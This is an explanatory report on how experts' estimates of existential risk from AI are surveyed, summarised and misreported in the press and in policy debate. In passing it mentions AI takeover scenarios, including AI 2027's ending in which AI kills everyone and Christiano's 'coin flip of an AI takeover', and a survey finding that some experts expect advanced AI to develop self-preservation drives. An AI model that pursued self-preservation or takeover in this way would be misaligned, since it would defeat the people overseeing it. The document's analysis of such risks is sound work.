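AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average researcher contacted. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Women were also less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, though they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took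 part less often and gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would have made the survey's risk estimates too low.

These checks can't detect bias among people of the same age, sex and background. The best evidence on that bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to take a survey about AI risk, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so it is unlikely that people already very worried about AI produced the overall 5% median. This evidence is weaker support for the claim that half of respondents gave 10% or more, because a modest bias could move that share by several points without changing the median.

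AI Impacts concedes that the outcome its survey asked about is unclear. Some respondents wrote about disasters other than extinction, and they may have assigned little of the risk to literal extinction. So "extinction" is probably the least reliable part of the claim, although AI Impacts encourages its use by putting the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

Grace also defends asking for such uncertain guesses. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. That conclusion would hold even if the true share who worry were a third instead of a half.

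### One set of answers, four headlines

Suppose eleven researchers give these chances of an AI catastrophe: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. These invented answers have the same median and mean as the real answers about future AI advances, and a similar share of them are 10% or more.

| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% |
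| Mean | 16.2% | AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at one in six |
| Gave 10% or more | 5 of 11 | Nearly half of AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe |
| Gave less than 50% | 9 of 11 | Four in five AI researchers think we'll probably avoid catastrophe |

The mean is so much higher than the median because two researchers answered 50% and 75%. Without their answers, the mean would have been 5.9% and the median would still have been 5%.

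The share depends on where the threshold is and whether answers exactly at the threshold count. Five of the eleven gave at least 10%, but only three gave more than 10%. Many people answer in round numbers, so this matters in real surveys too. Grace and colleagues write in one passage that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance", although the chart they cite counts everyone who gave 10% or higher.

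The researchers' answers varied widely, which none of these figures shows. In 2022, 25% of respondents answered 0% to the "extremely bad" question. Grace (2023) found in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that 9% answered 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. The median was 5% in both years.

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, several news outlets reported the median. Felton (2024) wrote in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that researchers put the odds "at around five percent". BroBible, which had reported the year before that half of researchers thought AI could cause extinction, now ran *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*. Its writer remarked that one might expect the number to be "a little bit higher". Answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts had asked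 in both years hardly changed, but a reader who followed only these headlines could have concluded that researchers had become much less worried.

Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but this mixed up two questions. The median answer was 5% for the question about future AI advances in general and 10% for the question about losing control of AI. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* led instead with timelines, and The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* led with the disagreement among researchers, arguably the survey's clearest finding.

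Campaigners have tended to pick higher figures. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives the average for 2023 as 14% to 19.4%, depending on the wording. That range is correct for the three extinction questions but leaves out the 9% average for "extremely bad" outcomes. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 48% from 2022, although the figure for the same question was 38% in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues for strict controls but uses the newer 38% and mentions that the question assumed AI would outperform humans at every task.

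### Superforecasters and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower estimates. Most of its superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of an earlier US government tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 10% for the experts' 3%, so it is much less precise than it looks. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters gave 1% and the domain experts 6%, according to Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

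The tournament's 3% and AI Impacts' 5% don't necessarily conflict. The 3% covers only extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The 5% also covers permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts gave most respondents no deadline.

In a newer project, the institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers as forecasts conditional on how capable AI becomes by 2030. With slow progress it is a useful assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

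| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are more informative than a single number because readers can see how much the risk depends on the pace of progress. A headline could still leave out that condition and truthfully put the risk by 2100 at 2% or at 10%.

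The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. So the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't reflect a general belief that AI is safe.

The institute has misreported one of its own survey results. In 2025 it asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Some of the pedestrians who misread rain forecasts had made the reverse mistake, interpreting a probability as the share of forecasters who expected rain.

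Who answers a survey can affect the result even more than the wording does. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event began and gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Most of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend, although the question was also slightly different and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

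Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included articles about these surveys.

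### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether experts who worry about AI risk know different things from those who are skeptical of it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. They rated how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

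The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

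Field suggests explaining these concepts better would be a good place to start. But his survey can't show that learning about them makes people more worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. The safety researchers in his sample were the most familiar with the concepts and the most concerned, and most of them came from a single fellowship program. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher risk estimates than people who had thought little about them. So familiarity may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

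The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more directly by bringing together 22 people, half of them skeptical about AI risk and half concerned. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The participants spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, after which the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Since most of the gap remained, ignorance of the other side's arguments can't explain it.

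The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and how severe it would be.

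## Public disputes over AI risk numbers

In September 2026, two short posts by AI researchers alarmed Congress. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed and added a number: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, quotes both men.

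Hubinger named an event (AI kills all humans) and a period (ten years), which is more than many people do when they give a p(doom). Reporters and commentators still changed his estimate. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) kept the ten years in the headline, but *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) left them out. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity "by 2030". Shendruk may have confused his deadline with Coxon's. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 3% or 4% chance by 2030.

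Other writers changed the strength of the claim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, turned it into a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a billion. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, wrote that the people racing to build superintelligence had "already calculated the odds", although Hubinger had only given his personal view. The AI critic Gary Marcus titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, denying a claim that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had made. In the text, Marcus (2026) describes Coxon's claim more accurately, as a warning that humans "might not be here in five years". He also defends Coxon against false stories that people were spreading about Coxon's career to discredit him.

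Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session. None of the lawmakers quoted by Solender or Geo News mentioned the 10%. They seem to have treated the posts as an alarm, and might have reacted much the same to 3% or 40%. But one senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility.

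Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) as evidence that people interpret the same numbers in wildly different ways.

### Personal estimates in 2026

The table shows some recent estimates, with the event and period each person named. The estimates come from Geo News, Scribner, EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) and Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026).

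| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (August) | 10–20% | "Doom", not defined further | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind (October) | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board (November) | "Maybe 20 percent" | AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year |

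Older figures still circulate alongside these. Scribner lists 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% for Elon Musk. Shendruk lists more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and "more than 0%" for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. She defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction but includes Amodei's 10% to 25%, which covers more than extinction. Scribner describes it more carefully, as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

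Hinton doesn't put much weight on his own number. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Christiano gave two numbers in the same talk, and Wilkins combined them. Christiano said that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the world would face "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". His overall estimate for the coming year was the 20% in the table, which also covers harms short of a takeover. Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". He takes the probability from the first forecast and the deadline from the second, and drops the condition about how companies build AI. Anyone who read only the opening would think Christiano's estimate for the next year was more than twice as high as it was.

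### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most disputed forecasts of recent years, was about when powerful AI would arrive. It describes a scenario in which, during 2027, AI learns to do all the programming at a leading company, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

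"AI 2027" uses the year 2027 because it was the mode of the forecast, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecast gave a 50% chance, and it can be years away from the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. She also gives a 70% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

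Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. His co-author Scott Alexander disclosed this on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that it would have been "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that progress would probably be slower. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed scenario can be valuable even if that particular version is unlikely.

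In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists its authors' past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
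| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, but many reporters described a much larger change. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also noted that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity, so the headline was wrong about what had been delayed. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the authors were "backpedaling" from a prediction that autonomous coding would probably arrive by 2027.

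According to AI Futures Project, reporters had compared the old mode with a new median or similar figure. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast on the group's website that used Lifland's assumptions. The group accepted part of the blame for not displaying its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The title was also a problem because it gave one year with no probability. The scenario had no note at the top about the mode and the medians until November 2025.

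The error was still appearing in October, when Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both years were wrong, and by then he had been moving his dates earlier for months. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) made a similar mistake in *The Economics of p(doom)*, listing 2027 as the scenario's "expected" arrival date for AI that can do every economically valuable task.

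In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents were improving faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group shortened its timelines again, slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers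 in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

This somewhat supports the scenario, but it also counts against the authors' forecasting. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. They also repeated the press's mistake in their subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, because "will" is much stronger than a range of 35% to 65%.

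Other analysts read the same evidence differently. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but has grown less comfortable with that position. He thinks computing power for experiments is probably one cause of the acceleration, and that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work. Naam compares the scenario with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and finds that the gap widened from June to October. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because AI research could be speeding up even though AI still fails at many long, messy tasks.

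### Claims that time has refuted the warnings

Critics have repeatedly claimed that events have disproved warnings about AI. To check such a claim, we need to know what probability the forecaster gave, what period it covered, and whether that period is over.

| Claim | A prominent warning at the time | Has its period ended? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (August 2025) | *AI 2027*: 2027 is the most likely year for a rapid takeoff | No |
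| AGI any time soon has been "disproven" (September 2025) | Kokotajlo: a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | No |
| Coxon's warning resembles failed prophecies (September 2026) | Coxon: AI could kill everyone this decade, no probability given | No |

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the claim in the first row. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his argument. He said "doomers" had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models were instead clustering at similar levels and overtaking one another. That was evidence that a takeoff had not begun by August 2025, but it didn't contradict *AI 2027*, which had forecast one for 2027. Sacks also said the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

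Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, made the claim in the second row. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* compares such claims to dismissing a November 2019 warning about Covid as a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you know is sick. The comparison shows why it was too early to dismiss the warning about AI, but not that the warning was right, since someone whose prophecy is about to fail could make the same comparison.

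The claim in the third row comes from Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial published three days after Coxon's post. It quotes him as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" but omits that he was describing what AI developers believe. It places the quote beside a 1970 prediction by the biologist Paul Ehrlich that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. Ehrlich said what would happen and when, so by 1980 he was clearly wrong. Coxon said only that something could happen, and his deadline is still years away.

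A long record of failed prophecies is a fair reason to be skeptical of a new one. But it is weaker evidence about extinction than about famine, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

Forecasters can fairly lower a forecast before its deadline if progress is slower than they expected. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians to later dates for that reason. But evidence that AGI will take longer is not evidence that it will be safe, and reporters who wrote about a delayed "destruction of humanity" confused the two.

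Short deadlines test forecasters much better than the year 2100 does, and some are now close. In February 2024 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within three years. If it hasn't arrived by February 2027, the outcome will be one he considered about as likely as not. Christiano's one-year forecast, which gave the danger a 20% chance, ends in November 2027. If nothing terrible happens, the result will favor a skeptic who gave the danger almost no chance by only 1.25 to 1. If he gave 20% every year for five years and nothing terrible happened in any of them, the results would favor the skeptic by about 3 to 1.

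### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on AI risk estimates. They say that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the claim seriously without seeing their evidence. They think AI forecasters should also have to back up their estimates with evidence, but can't do so in any of the usual ways.

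One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer chooses. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

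Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. They can extrapolate to large impacts and use physics to estimate the damage. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

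The remaining basis for risk estimates is personal judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that these estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. They also read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation similar to anyone else's.

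A good track record might still show whose judgment to trust, but they argue that it can't do so for rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability, and another, G, who matches F except that she never goes below 1%. G would therefore call a one-in-a-million danger a 1% danger. Let ε be her minimum of 0.01. The number of forecasts needed to be 95% sure that F outscores G is roughly:

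Logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴, or 100 million

Brier score: 1/ε⁶, or one trillion

The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The numbers are enormous because F and G disagree on only about one event in a hundred, and even then their scores hardly differ.

These figures exaggerate the problem because F and G forecast different sets of events in the example. If they answered the same questions, their luck would mostly cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would involve events rare enough for F and G to disagree. A weather service could collect that many, but nobody could for global catastrophes. Skill at forecasting rare storms also might not carry over to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds even though their numbers are too high.

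Critics also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way.

Defenders of these forecasts answer that people can give useful probabilities for events with no close precedent. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11. This shows useful judgment about an unusual event, though wars have far more precedents than AI takeovers do. It also doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree that unique events can have probabilities but object to using AI risk estimates to justify costly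 policies.

Even if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, a government can't avoid making an assumption about it. If it turns down a safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also make assumptions about the risk when they advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and say that such restrictions would probably increase it. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which suggests a limit of about 0.015%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any p(doom) a wild guess, but he gives an estimate without a number when he says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

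Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is an argument about legitimacy: a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the probability behind them. People who think the risk is high can reasonably reply that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe. This is a disagreement about political principles, which neither side can settle with better forecasts.

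Growiec and Prettner try to avoid needing a precise number. In their economic model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning, because a large enough loss can make drastic action seem justified at almost any probability. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

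They do support forecasting AI's performance on tests and its economic effects, and they want anyone who publishes a forecast to explain how they made it. Their case is convincing against a government that restricts AI because of one unexplained number, but weaker against a government that asks whether a safeguard would be worthwhile at risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

### Objections from people who worry about AI

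Some people who fear AI also want to drop the term "p(doom)". *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that it can mean, among other things, the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after someone builds superintelligence. People can argue about p(doom) without noticing that they have different questions in mind.

In an example from a reader's comment on the essay, Alice says her p(doom) is 90% and Bob says his is 5%. Alice's number is the probability that humans lose control of their future, while Bob's is the probability that AI kills everyone. Both expect humans to lose control and most people to survive. They disagree about whether AI is worth that outcome, but they never discuss this because they are arguing about the numbers.

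The term also leaves out what people do about the danger. When Turner gave his one-in-three estimate, he said, "It depends on what we do next." A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain the problem. If we were sure to deflect any asteroid that threatened Earth, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but we would be wrong to conclude that we needn't prepare. Scientists can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk as if nobody intervened. AI risk has no such clear baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

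*Stop talking about p(doom)* also complains that the term has come to signal group membership. Some people who worry about AI use a high number to show that they belong, and their opponents dismiss the whole group as "doomers". Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, make the same complaint. If they are right, some stated numbers partly express loyalty and are weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Dropping the term might not help much, though, because, as another commenter pointed out, believing that AI might kill everyone marks a person as a member of the group far more clearly than the word "p(doom)" does.

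The essay recommends plain phrases for general audiences, such as "It's risky." It points out that campaigners convinced the public of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without centering their arguments on probabilities. Plain phrases are harder to mock than a percentage, but they are also vaguer, since "It's risky" could describe Hubinger's estimate or one a thousand times lower.

### How common these errors are

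Case histories show that people misreport AI risk estimates in both directions, but they don't show how often, because people collect and share errors rather than accurate reports. AI Futures Project named the newspapers that had misread its forecasts but didn't count the ones that had read them correctly. To measure the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of articles that mention a risk estimate and compare each one with the forecaster's original statement.

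The effects of the errors are even harder to determine. Lawmakers called for new AI rules within days of Hubinger's post, but Coxon had already alarmed them without giving any probability.

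## Ways of stating AI risk estimates, and the evidence for each

Within a day of Hubinger's post, researchers and the public were interpreting his 10% differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. People outside the labs increasingly took it as a safety warning, since almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

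Researchers and commentators have suggested many ways to state AI risk estimates more clearly. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from weather, climate and medicine. Apparently nobody has run a randomized experiment to compare what the public understands when the same AI risk estimate is given in different formats.

### The event, the period and the source

The simplest improvement is to say what would happen, by when and under what conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could still be lower than Irving's, because he may expect regulation.

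A forecast with a clear deadline can still mislead readers about when the risk is greatest. *Communicating uncertain climate futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues) examined 17 earlier reviews of risk communication, most of them about health. One of them found that people often think a risk is greatest at the end of a given period. Some readers may therefore take "by 2100" to mean "around 2100", even if the forecaster expects most of the danger much sooner. A forecaster could prevent this by giving the chance by each of several dates, but that would make the statement longer. Length is the main drawback of all these details, because reporters cut them. Hubinger gave only an event and a period, and some reporters still left out the period.

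Listeners also need to know where a number came from. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) argues that people expect an expert's probability to come from a well-understood procedure, as rain forecasts and surgery odds usually do. Valentine compares an AI researcher who gives a risk estimate to a financial adviser who says a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that this was a guess. The client would feel misled even if the adviser had believed the number.

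Climate research gives this argument some support. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood uncertain findings better when told why the findings were uncertain. An AI expert who says "this is my personal judgment" may sound less authoritative, but she protects herself against the complaint in the headline of Wright (2026), *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, because she isn't presenting her judgment as science.

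### "1 in 10" or 10%

Craig and colleagues found no consensus that either percentages or frequencies, such as "1 in 10", are better, in line with the weather research. Some people recommend frequencies because they seem more concrete. Craig and colleagues also found that people compare risks more easily when the second number stays the same, as in "1 in 10" and "2 in 10" rather than "1 in 10" and "1 in 5". A writer comparing extinction estimates of 0.1%, 3% and 25% could therefore give them as 1, 30 and 250 in 1,000.

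AI has no set of similar cases from which to calculate how often catastrophe occurs. A forecaster who says "1 in 10" is only describing how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a rate calculated from past catastrophes.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public gave different estimates of extinction risk when asked in percentages than when asked in odds. But the experiment didn't test which format helps people understand someone else's estimate. Printing both formats, as in "10% (1 in 10)", takes little space and is a reasonable choice until someone tests it.

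### Standard verbal scales

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance of 66% to 100% and "unlikely" as 0% to 33%. US intelligence agencies define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. The table compares both scales with the labels that Greg Kestin and Nate Soares put on the answers in their 2026 survey about AI risk at Harvard.

| Chance | UN climate panel | US intelligence agencies | Harvard survey |
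|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | No term | Very unlikely or impossible |
| 7% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible but unlikely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely | More likely than not |

Readers don't follow these scales closely. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, both for "very likely" and for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning, but they still didn't fully match it. Kause and colleagues recommend giving both ends of the range, as in "likely (66–100%)".

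Part of this pull toward 50% may be arithmetic, because someone who misreads a phrase that officially means 0% to 10% can hardly guess too low, so most mistakes raise the average. People also disagree widely about terms in the middle of the scale. In one medical study that Craig and colleagues cite, experts used "common" for a chance of 58.7%, while laypeople's interpretations ranged from 10% to 100%.

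For AI, the pull would usually make a risk sound larger, because many estimates are low. The scales are also too coarse to show the main disagreement. A skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could both call it "unlikely" on an IPCC-style scale. Nobody seems to have tested a standard scale on readers of AI estimates, but these problems are serious enough that a word should never replace the number.

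### Ranges and disagreement

Dario Amodei gave his estimate as a range of 10% to 25%. Experiments on climate forecasts suggest using a range could help his credibility. Kause and colleagues report that Americans found ranges more credible than single figures, and trusted projections of sea-level rise more when they were given as ranges. People also thought wide ranges were more likely to be correct, but less certain.

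A range of probabilities, however, differs from a range of sea levels because nobody will ever measure the true probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas the sea will eventually reach a height that can be compared with the range. Readers also can't tell what Amodei's two numbers represent. He might mean 10% if companies are careful and 25% if they aren't, or he might be unsure which number to choose. In 2025, he gave Axios only the higher figure. A forecaster who uses a range should explain what would make the lower or higher end correct.

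A range can also show how far experts disagree, which an average hides. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November favors the higher estimates over the lower ones by at least 2.7 to 1. Readers who had seen only the median couldn't have made that comparison.

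The middle half of the answers is usually more informative than the extremes. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero, but those are two people's opinions, and readers learn almost nothing from a range of 0% to 99%.

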